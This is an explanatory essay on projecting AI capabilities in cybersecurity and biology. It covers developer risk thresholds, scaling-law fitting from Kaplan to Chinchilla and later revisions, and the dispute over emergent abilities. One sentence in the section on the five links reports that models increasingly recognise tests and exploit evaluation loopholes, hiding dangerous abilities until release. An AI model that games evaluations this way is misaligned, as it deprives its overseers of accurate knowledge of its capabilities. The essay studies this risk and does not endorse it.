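# Projecting AI capabilities in biology and cybersecurity: scaling laws, forecasts and their uncertainty

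## What is being projected, and the steps it takes

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as the newest in OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude series. They write text and code, and can use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. Governments, laboratories and independent researchers try to project how good future models will be at work that matters for security, above all in cybersecurity and biology, because safeguards, tests and laws take time to prepare. The usual projection is that frontier models will become more capable in these domains over the next few years.

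OpenAI made this projection for cybersecurity in December 2025. Its evidence came from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company expected its upcoming models to continue this trend and was already planning as though each new one might reach the level it calls High. Two scores three months apart show a rise, but they are not enough to establish a rate, and they don't measure how much the models would help a real attacker.

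### Direction, rate and consequence

The simplest claim is that later models will do better than earlier ones. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. In late 2023, models completed 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning tasks for a person with less than a year of experience. Two years later they completed 50%, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

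A claim about rate is more demanding because it specifies a level and a date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubled roughly every eight months, rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. If the length was one hour in mid-2025, doubling every eight months would bring it to eight hours by mid-2027, and doubling every four months would bring it to 64 hours. Both outcomes fit the claim about direction, but the first is a day's work for an expert and the second is more than a week's. AISI treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time and warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". In a shorter summary, AISI adds that the trends may not continue, but that governments should take seriously the possibility that they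 will.

The claim about consequence is that attackers will achieve more in the world. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". He compares two biology results. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in an actual laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, but the difference between the results is a reason not to assume that a model that helps people write protocols will help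 them as much in the laboratory.

The most widely backed statement about AI progress to 2030 comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries. According to the report, progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically". Shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research could cause an acceleration. The report divides this range into four scenarios from the OECD, summarised by the law firm Trowers: progress stalls; it slows, leaving useful assistants with incremental gains; it continues rapidly, producing expert collaborators with high autonomy; or it accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people in remote work. Capability still rises in all but the first scenario, so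 the wide disagreement is mostly about how fast it will rise.

### The terms of training and testing

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, which *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) defines as "the chunks of text a model reads and writes". A token is often a word or part of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the correct one. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, and effective compute is training compute adjusted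 for that gain.

Training loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. If a text has N tokens and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the probability were one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 4 in these two cases. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to understanding the advance of AI, and he proposes that developers use perplexity as a common measure.

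Loss describes pretraining, the long first stage on a large body of text. Developers then refine the model for particular uses and train it to work through problems step by step, so they need other measures of what the finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models. It stops being useful at saturation, when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish between them. Scores also depend on elicitation, which is how testers bring out a model's ability through prompting, tools and the token budget (how much text the model may read and write during an attempt). On the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench, AISI found that in late 2024 the best external scaffolds, meaning software built around a model to give it tools or split up its tasks, raised average success by almost 40% over the best model with minimal support. A trend in scores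 can therefore reflect better testing as well as better models.

Uplift is how much better people perform with an AI model than with only other resources. Testers measure it with a controlled trial, often assigning participants to the two groups at random. A model's high benchmark score does not guarantee uplift, because the benchmark does not measure how well people perform when they use the model.

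### Why cybersecurity and biology

Developers track some capabilities more closely than others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a capability must meet before the company tracks it closely. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible causal path from it to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these conditions: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry taken together, and AI that improves AI. Nuclear weapons are in a lower category for further research. Musheno's reasoning suggests why, since a model that can explain uranium enrichment still cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material.

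Events have strengthened the case for focusing on biology and cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also cite analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

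A cybersecurity test can come fairly close to a real attack, because an attack on a computer network takes place entirely on computers. Coding skill is also comparatively easy to train, because a program can often check automatically whether code works. Work in biology, by contrast, depends on materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, as CSIS stresses, and a written test covers none of these.

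Defenders in both domains use the same tools as attackers, so harm does not rise in fixed proportion to capability. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

### The thresholds that projections aim at

A forecast that models will be "more capable" is hard to act on, so developers have defined capability thresholds in advance as specific targets for projections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains their conditional logic: if a model exceeds a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer must introduce stricter safeguards.

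OpenAI uses two levels. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic separates help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). The table's description of CB-1 follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, and its description of CB-2 follows ConductAtlas' summary of version 3.3 of the policy, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. A zero-day exploit is a method of attack that uses a previously unknown software flaw, and a hardened system is one whose operators have protected it well.

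| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to a novice with a basic technical background, so that he or she can create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, connected to equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
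| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | With tools but no human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems that are in actual use, and build working zero-day exploits for them; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
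| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Functionally replace world-leading specialists in the development of novel chemical or biological weapons from start to finish |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what those safeguards must be.

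Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many" leave a good deal to judgement. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that firms still have to decide for themselves how much uplift counts as significant. The date on which a model crosses a threshold can also be unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its model Astra met the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, said that Astra did meet it. Whether a forecast that named a month was correct could therefore depend on which announcement counts.

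The definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the newer wording appears harder to meet. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then took effect on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting its own framework, but in late October Help Net Security was still describing the thresholds of April 2025. A projection that a model will "reach Critical by 2028" means little unless the forecaster specifies which version of the framework it refers to.

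### Five links from inputs to effects

Getting from data centres to attacks takes a chain of inferences with five links.

1. Inputs are the compute, data and algorithmic efficiency that go into a model, and their growth can slow if developers run short of chips, text, electricity or money.
2. Training loss should fall as inputs grow, but a formula fitted to past training runs may not hold for much larger runs or for different data.
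3. Scores on general tasks should rise as loss falls, yet they can also move without it, because later training adds abilities that pretraining loss does not register.
4. Performance on domain-specific tasks, in cybersecurity or biology, can lag behind general ability because models improve unevenly.
5. Effects in the world depend on people, materials and defences that the tests leave out.

These failures can make forecasts too low or too high. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interprets OpenAI's published figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecaster who had looked only at the loss would have greatly underestimated that progress. In biology,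 a forecaster could just as easily have guessed too high, because AISI found that models had surpassed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions but still struggled to design plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

Few projections go through all five links. AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time starts at the fourth, because AISI plots performance on cyber tasks against calendar time and leaves out compute and loss. This avoids several uncertain steps but assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at about the same pace. Forecasters who start from compute can examine that assumption, but they then have to convert loss into ability, and past attempts to do so have a poor record. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The Frontier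 Model Forum similarly says that compute thresholds are the easiest kind to measure, but that a model trained with more compute does not always carry more risk.

The developers' thresholds are worded in terms of real critical systems and weapons that someone could deploy, so they belong to the fifth link. The evidence that a model has crossed one comes largely from the fourth. For example, a cyber range is a simulated network where testers can try attacks safely, but it may have no defenders. The Forum therefore advises firms to combine several kinds of evaluation, though it admits that it remains unclear which combination would show whether a threshold has been crossed. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

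## Fitting the law that links compute and data to training loss

Of the five links between inputs and effects, the one from compute and data to training loss has the best-tested formula. Researchers derive it from a series of small training runs, each using more compute than the last, with a larger model, more text or both. They record each model's loss on text kept out of training, fit a curve through the points, and extend it to a run that is too expensive to try more than once.

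The curve is usually a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor. With an exponent of −0.05, that factor is 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11% and a hundred times cuts it by 21%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes it tempting to extend the line beyond the data.

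### From Hestness to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu split large datasets into shards, each about twice the size of the last, and for each shard searched for the model with the lowest error on a separate set of examples. The searches used roughly 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For language models the exponents lay between −0.06 and −0.09, so doubling the text cut the loss by only 4% to 6%. Better architectures lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues expected the power law to fail for very small datasets, where a model can only guess, and for very large ones, where the remaining error cannot be removed by adding data.

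*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, studied how the loss of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, depends on model size and compute as well as data. The loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076, D^−0.095 or C^−0.050, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is compute, as long as the other two factors were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters therefore reduced the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on the loss.

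"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

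*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the large language models of the time were far too large for the amount of data they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. In the three estimates, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, the team used the same amount of compute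 as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks at a quarter of its size, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times the compute who followed the 2020 law would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Scaling both equally would multiply each by about 3.2. They attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. Models evaluated partway through that schedule would therefore have had a higher loss than they could have reached with a shorter one.

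That explanation has not held up well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected its set-up one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one of the paper's two datasets, the exponent for model size started at 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88 before a correction brought it to 0.73. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which the 2020 paper had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period of small steps that was too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run, the change that Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation called for, lowered it only to 0.57. When Porian and colleagues instead tuned the training settings for each model size, they got 0.50 without lowering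 the learning rate at the end of training.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters in 2020. They excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula, excluded embeddings from the parameter count and used only the model sizes from the 2020 study. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73.

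These two accounts differ on how much each cause contributed to the error, but both trace it to peculiarities of small models that fade with size. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the flawed set-up, their straight line fit the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.999) but still predicted the wrong model size for a large compute budget.

### The formula, worked through

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

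L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because the next word of a text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and B/D^β the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

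Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). N^0.34 is about 4,868, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,517, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. Adding the irreducible 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla.

Making both N and D ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute. The size penalty then falls to 0.038 and the data penalty to 0.086, which gives a loss of 1.81. The reducible part of the loss (everything above E) halves from 0.247 to 0.124, but the total loss falls by only 6%.

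In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to replicate this fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered each model's loss from the colour of its dot in the published graph. Their fit to 240 of these points has noticeably different constants from the original.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
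| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Reducible part, before and after | 0.247 and 0.124 | 0.157 and 0.069 |

The two versions' predicted losses differ by less than 0.04 for Chinchilla and by about 0.07 for a model trained with a hundred times the compute. The original constants predict a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, just below 1.817, the replication's estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach. That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03.

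Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original fit. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by around 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping condition. The original team confirmed this. The early stop also explains the suspiciously narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

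The bad constants also imply the wrong split of compute between model size and data. At the best split, using slightly more compute on either one lowers loss by the same amount, so αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that it should have been a smaller model trained on more text, at roughly 70 tokens per parameter. The replication's constants give 0.028 for both, which agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter actually used. The replication therefore removed a contradiction within the 2022 paper and strengthened the case for its main advice.

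### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test that persuaded many people that such laws can predict a large model's loss. OpenAI fitted the simpler curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve, without any partial results from that run, to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The actual loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

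A forecast made in advance, across a factor of 10,000 in compute, is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted to finished runs, but this was a single run reported by its own developer. OpenAI published neither the constants nor the amount of compute, so *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) had to recover the points from the published graph with image-recognition software. OpenAI had also worked hard to make its training methods behave the same way at every size. The result shows that a developer with a tightly controlled recipe can predict its own loss. It doesn't give the same assurance to an outsider guessing at a competitor's recipe, or to anyone forecasting task scores, a harder problem on which OpenAI had only partial success.

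Using the law to forecast when models will reach a given level is also difficult because loss curves are so flat at large scale that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. In the worked example, lowering the loss by 1% from 1.81 takes almost three times the compute. A prediction can therefore be very close on loss and still give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

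### Theories of the power law

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the form of their equation from statistical theory. A model of limited size can represent only some ways of predicting text, so it can't match an ideal predictor. Limited training keeps it from reaching even the best performance its size allows. For simple two-layer networks, theory suggests that the size penalty should shrink as 1/N^0.5, and standard results on step-by-step training suggest that the data penalty should shrink as 1/D^0.5 at best. The fitted exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, are well below 0.5. The theory explains why the equation has separate terms for size and data and why each might be a power law, but it doesn't predict the rate of improvement, which forecasters need most.

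Another possible explanation is the distribution of the data. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) built the simplest model he could that produces power laws with any exponent, and asked whether they depend on how the data are distributed. Suppose a learner can answer only about items it has already seen, and the k-th most common item appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.39. After n examples, the learner has seen most items with a frequency above about 1/n. Its errors come from the rarer items, whose combined share of the data shrinks roughly as n^−0.28, which happens to match the data exponent of 2022. On this account, progress is slow because language has a very long tail of rare things to learn.

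This would fit Hestness and colleagues' observation that better architectures shifted the curve without making it steeper. But a language model does more than memorise, and no one has measured the "items" in real text well enough to calculate the exponent before training a model. The toy model also leaves out model size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, called power laws only a good candidate, because researchers had seldom run statistical tests or tried other kinds of curve. Without a theory that determines the exponents, the case for extrapolating is mainly that the curve has held so far.

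### How a fit goes wrong

A series of training runs that covers too narrow a range of sizes leaves the fitted curve poorly determined. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with compute budgets up to 50 times larger. The formula's errors grew as the difference in compute widened.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how wide the uncertainty can be. They took four ladders from published work and looked for all versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure had picked. They then extended each version to 300 times the largest training run. The most pessimistic version predicted that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one predicted, depending on the ladder. Part of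 this spread arose because the standard procedure had often missed the best fit. But better fitting does not always solve the problem. On an artificial ladder, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

This is consistent with the GPT-4 result because the two measure different things. OpenAI reported an accurate prediction of loss, whereas Mlodozeniec and Frei's factors are in compute, and the curve is so flat that a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. OpenAI also fitted only three constants rather than five, and all its runs followed the same recipe. When projecting capability, it is sensible to report the whole range of curves that fit about equally well.

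Badly tuned small runs change the slope of the fitted curve, as the long warm-up did in 2020. Large runs can be badly tuned too. When the loss of Hestness and colleagues' larger models rose above the trend, adjusting the learning rate and the amount of text per step usually closed much of the gap. An apparent slowdown among the largest runs may therefore be a training fault, and only more runs can show whether it is. A literature survey cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable.

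The curve can also bend, because the loss must level off eventually. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, but their equations had no irreducible term, E. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the true curve is not a straight line on logarithmic axes, and leaving out E makes the exponents look far too small and the fit much worse. Pearce and Song give the exponent for compute as 0.057 in the 2020 study, but 0.178 under the Chinchilla formula once E is subtracted. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature in how the best model size grows with compute, which their formula does not account for.

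Repeated data are a problem because D counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. The derivation assumes a single pass, and Hoffmann and colleagues claim that their results carry over to other datasets only when the model trains on the text no more than once. Chinchilla itself departed slightly from this condition, since it was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times.

In the worked example, suppose a developer wants to train on 14 trillion tokens but has only 1.4 trillion distinct ones and repeats them ten times. If repeated text were as useful as new text, the loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.81. If repetition didn't help at all, the data penalty would stay at 0.163 and the loss would fall only to 1.89, losing nearly two thirds of the gain. The true value of repetition probably lies in between. The formula's constants also depend on the kind of text, so a forecaster should not carry them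 over from one dataset to another. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula for C4, a public collection of web text, and found an irreducible loss of about 1.87.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the Chinchilla formula and corrects it at the edges. The formula simply adds its two penalties, so the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does, using 134 training runs of their own and 404 from another group. The old formula was accurate when size and data were in balance but off by several percent when one was large and the other small. Their replacement has one extra exponent, k:

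L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. On their own runs, the new formula cut the average error for models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other group's runs, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, although it did clearly better than the Chinchilla formula when only model size or only data went beyond the range. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly at extreme model sizes and amounts of data, for the same reason.

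The edges matter because many developers have good reason to work there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of its model can save money by training a smaller one on more tokens, because each answer then costs less. With the replication's constants, halving Chinchilla's parameters and doubling its tokens raises the predicted loss by only about 0.005.

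Researchers still disagree about the best ratio of training data to model size at large scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that under the Chinchilla formula the ratio changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). It stays nearly constant if α and β are about equal, as Chinchilla studies have tended to find. But even a small difference between the exponents can change the ratio greatly over many orders of magnitude of compute, and Videau and colleagues report that their formula and the old one differ a hundredfold on the best ratio at the compute of frontier models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for fitting scaling laws, found that the Chinchilla formula consistently extrapolated loss better than a simple power law of the 2020 kind, but that this advantage did not carry over to predicting the best model size. For projecting capability, accurate predictions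 of loss matter more.

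## Turning loss into scores on tasks

Even an accurate forecast of training loss does not by itself show when a model will gain a particular ability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a tiny share of tokens depends on any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on understanding software exploits, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.1. Its probability for the right token rises from about 14% to about 90%, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0002. That is far less than the 0.07 difference between the losses that the two published versions of the Chinchilla formula predict for a large run.

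To predict when AI models will gain an ability, a forecaster also has to know how the score on a task changes as loss falls. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether that relationship is regular enough to extrapolate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but improved only at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than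 guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

One of their cases shows that a score can stay at chance as models grow and still improve at a larger scale. Word in Context tests whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change of architecture, after training with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

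The scale at which an ability appears can also change. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger models trained with more compute had not, possibly because its training data were better. A statement such as "this task needs 10^23 FLOP" therefore applies only to the models of one period.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is right, and the model gets each token right with probability p, then it gets an n-token answer fully right with probability about p^n. Steady progress on single tokens therefore produces a sudden rise in the score for ten-token answers.

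| Accuracy per token | Loss on the answer's tokens | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time would most likely get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, and would appear to have no ability.

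Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of giving credit only for perfect answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then reviewed the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also created jumps on purpose by changing how they scored a family of image models that improved smoothly at reading handwritten digits. When they gave credit only for getting a whole group of digits right, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly.

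### What the scoring argument leaves open

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score matters most. An attack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so an attacker gains little from a model that reliably completes nine. The rise from 3% to 74% is therefore a real change in what people can do with the model, even if the underlying improvement is gradual. Under the scoring argument, a forecaster may be able to predict the rise, but only by measuring accuracy on the individual steps.

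The formula p^n also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. At 70% accuracy per token, independent errors leave 3% of ten-token answers fully correct. If the errors were instead concentrated so that 30% of answers were wrong in every token, the other 70% would be fully correct. Accuracy per token is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only that number can't tell which is closer to the truth.

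Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and judged it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while scores stayed near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict where scores would begin to rise sharply. Wei later added, in a reply to critics titled *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that plotting error rates on logarithmic axes leaves the shape of the curves the same.

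Some jumps remain even when the scoring changes, which is a more serious problem for the scoring argument. Schaeffer and colleagues had removed LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks by using the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same score to MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, and plotted the results against pretraining loss. Performance stayed flat until loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both can be right, but partial credit does not always smooth the curve.

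In small artificial problems the loss itself can drop abruptly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of networks learning parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Researchers found gradual progress only by looking at the network's internal weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, and Schaeffer and colleagues' claim was similar. They said that earlier reports of emergence might well be a mirage, but did not claim that models could never acquire an ability suddenly.

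### From loss to score in two stages

If scores follow loss in some regular way, a forecaster can predict them in two stages. He or she predicts the loss of a future model from its compute and data, and then converts the loss into a score using a curve fitted to smaller models. Loss is a better starting point than model size, because models that reach the same loss with different sizes and amounts of data tend to get similar scores. A common choice for the second curve is

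score = a × e^(cx) + b,

where x measures the model's error on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task.

Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. A hundredfold increase in compute would cut Chinchilla's loss by about 0.12 under the original Chinchilla constants, and by about 0.09 under Epoch AI's corrected ones. If each drop of 0.01 in loss added two points to the score on some task, a forecaster would expect a gain of about 25 points with the original constants and about 18 with the corrected ones, before allowing for any error in the second curve.

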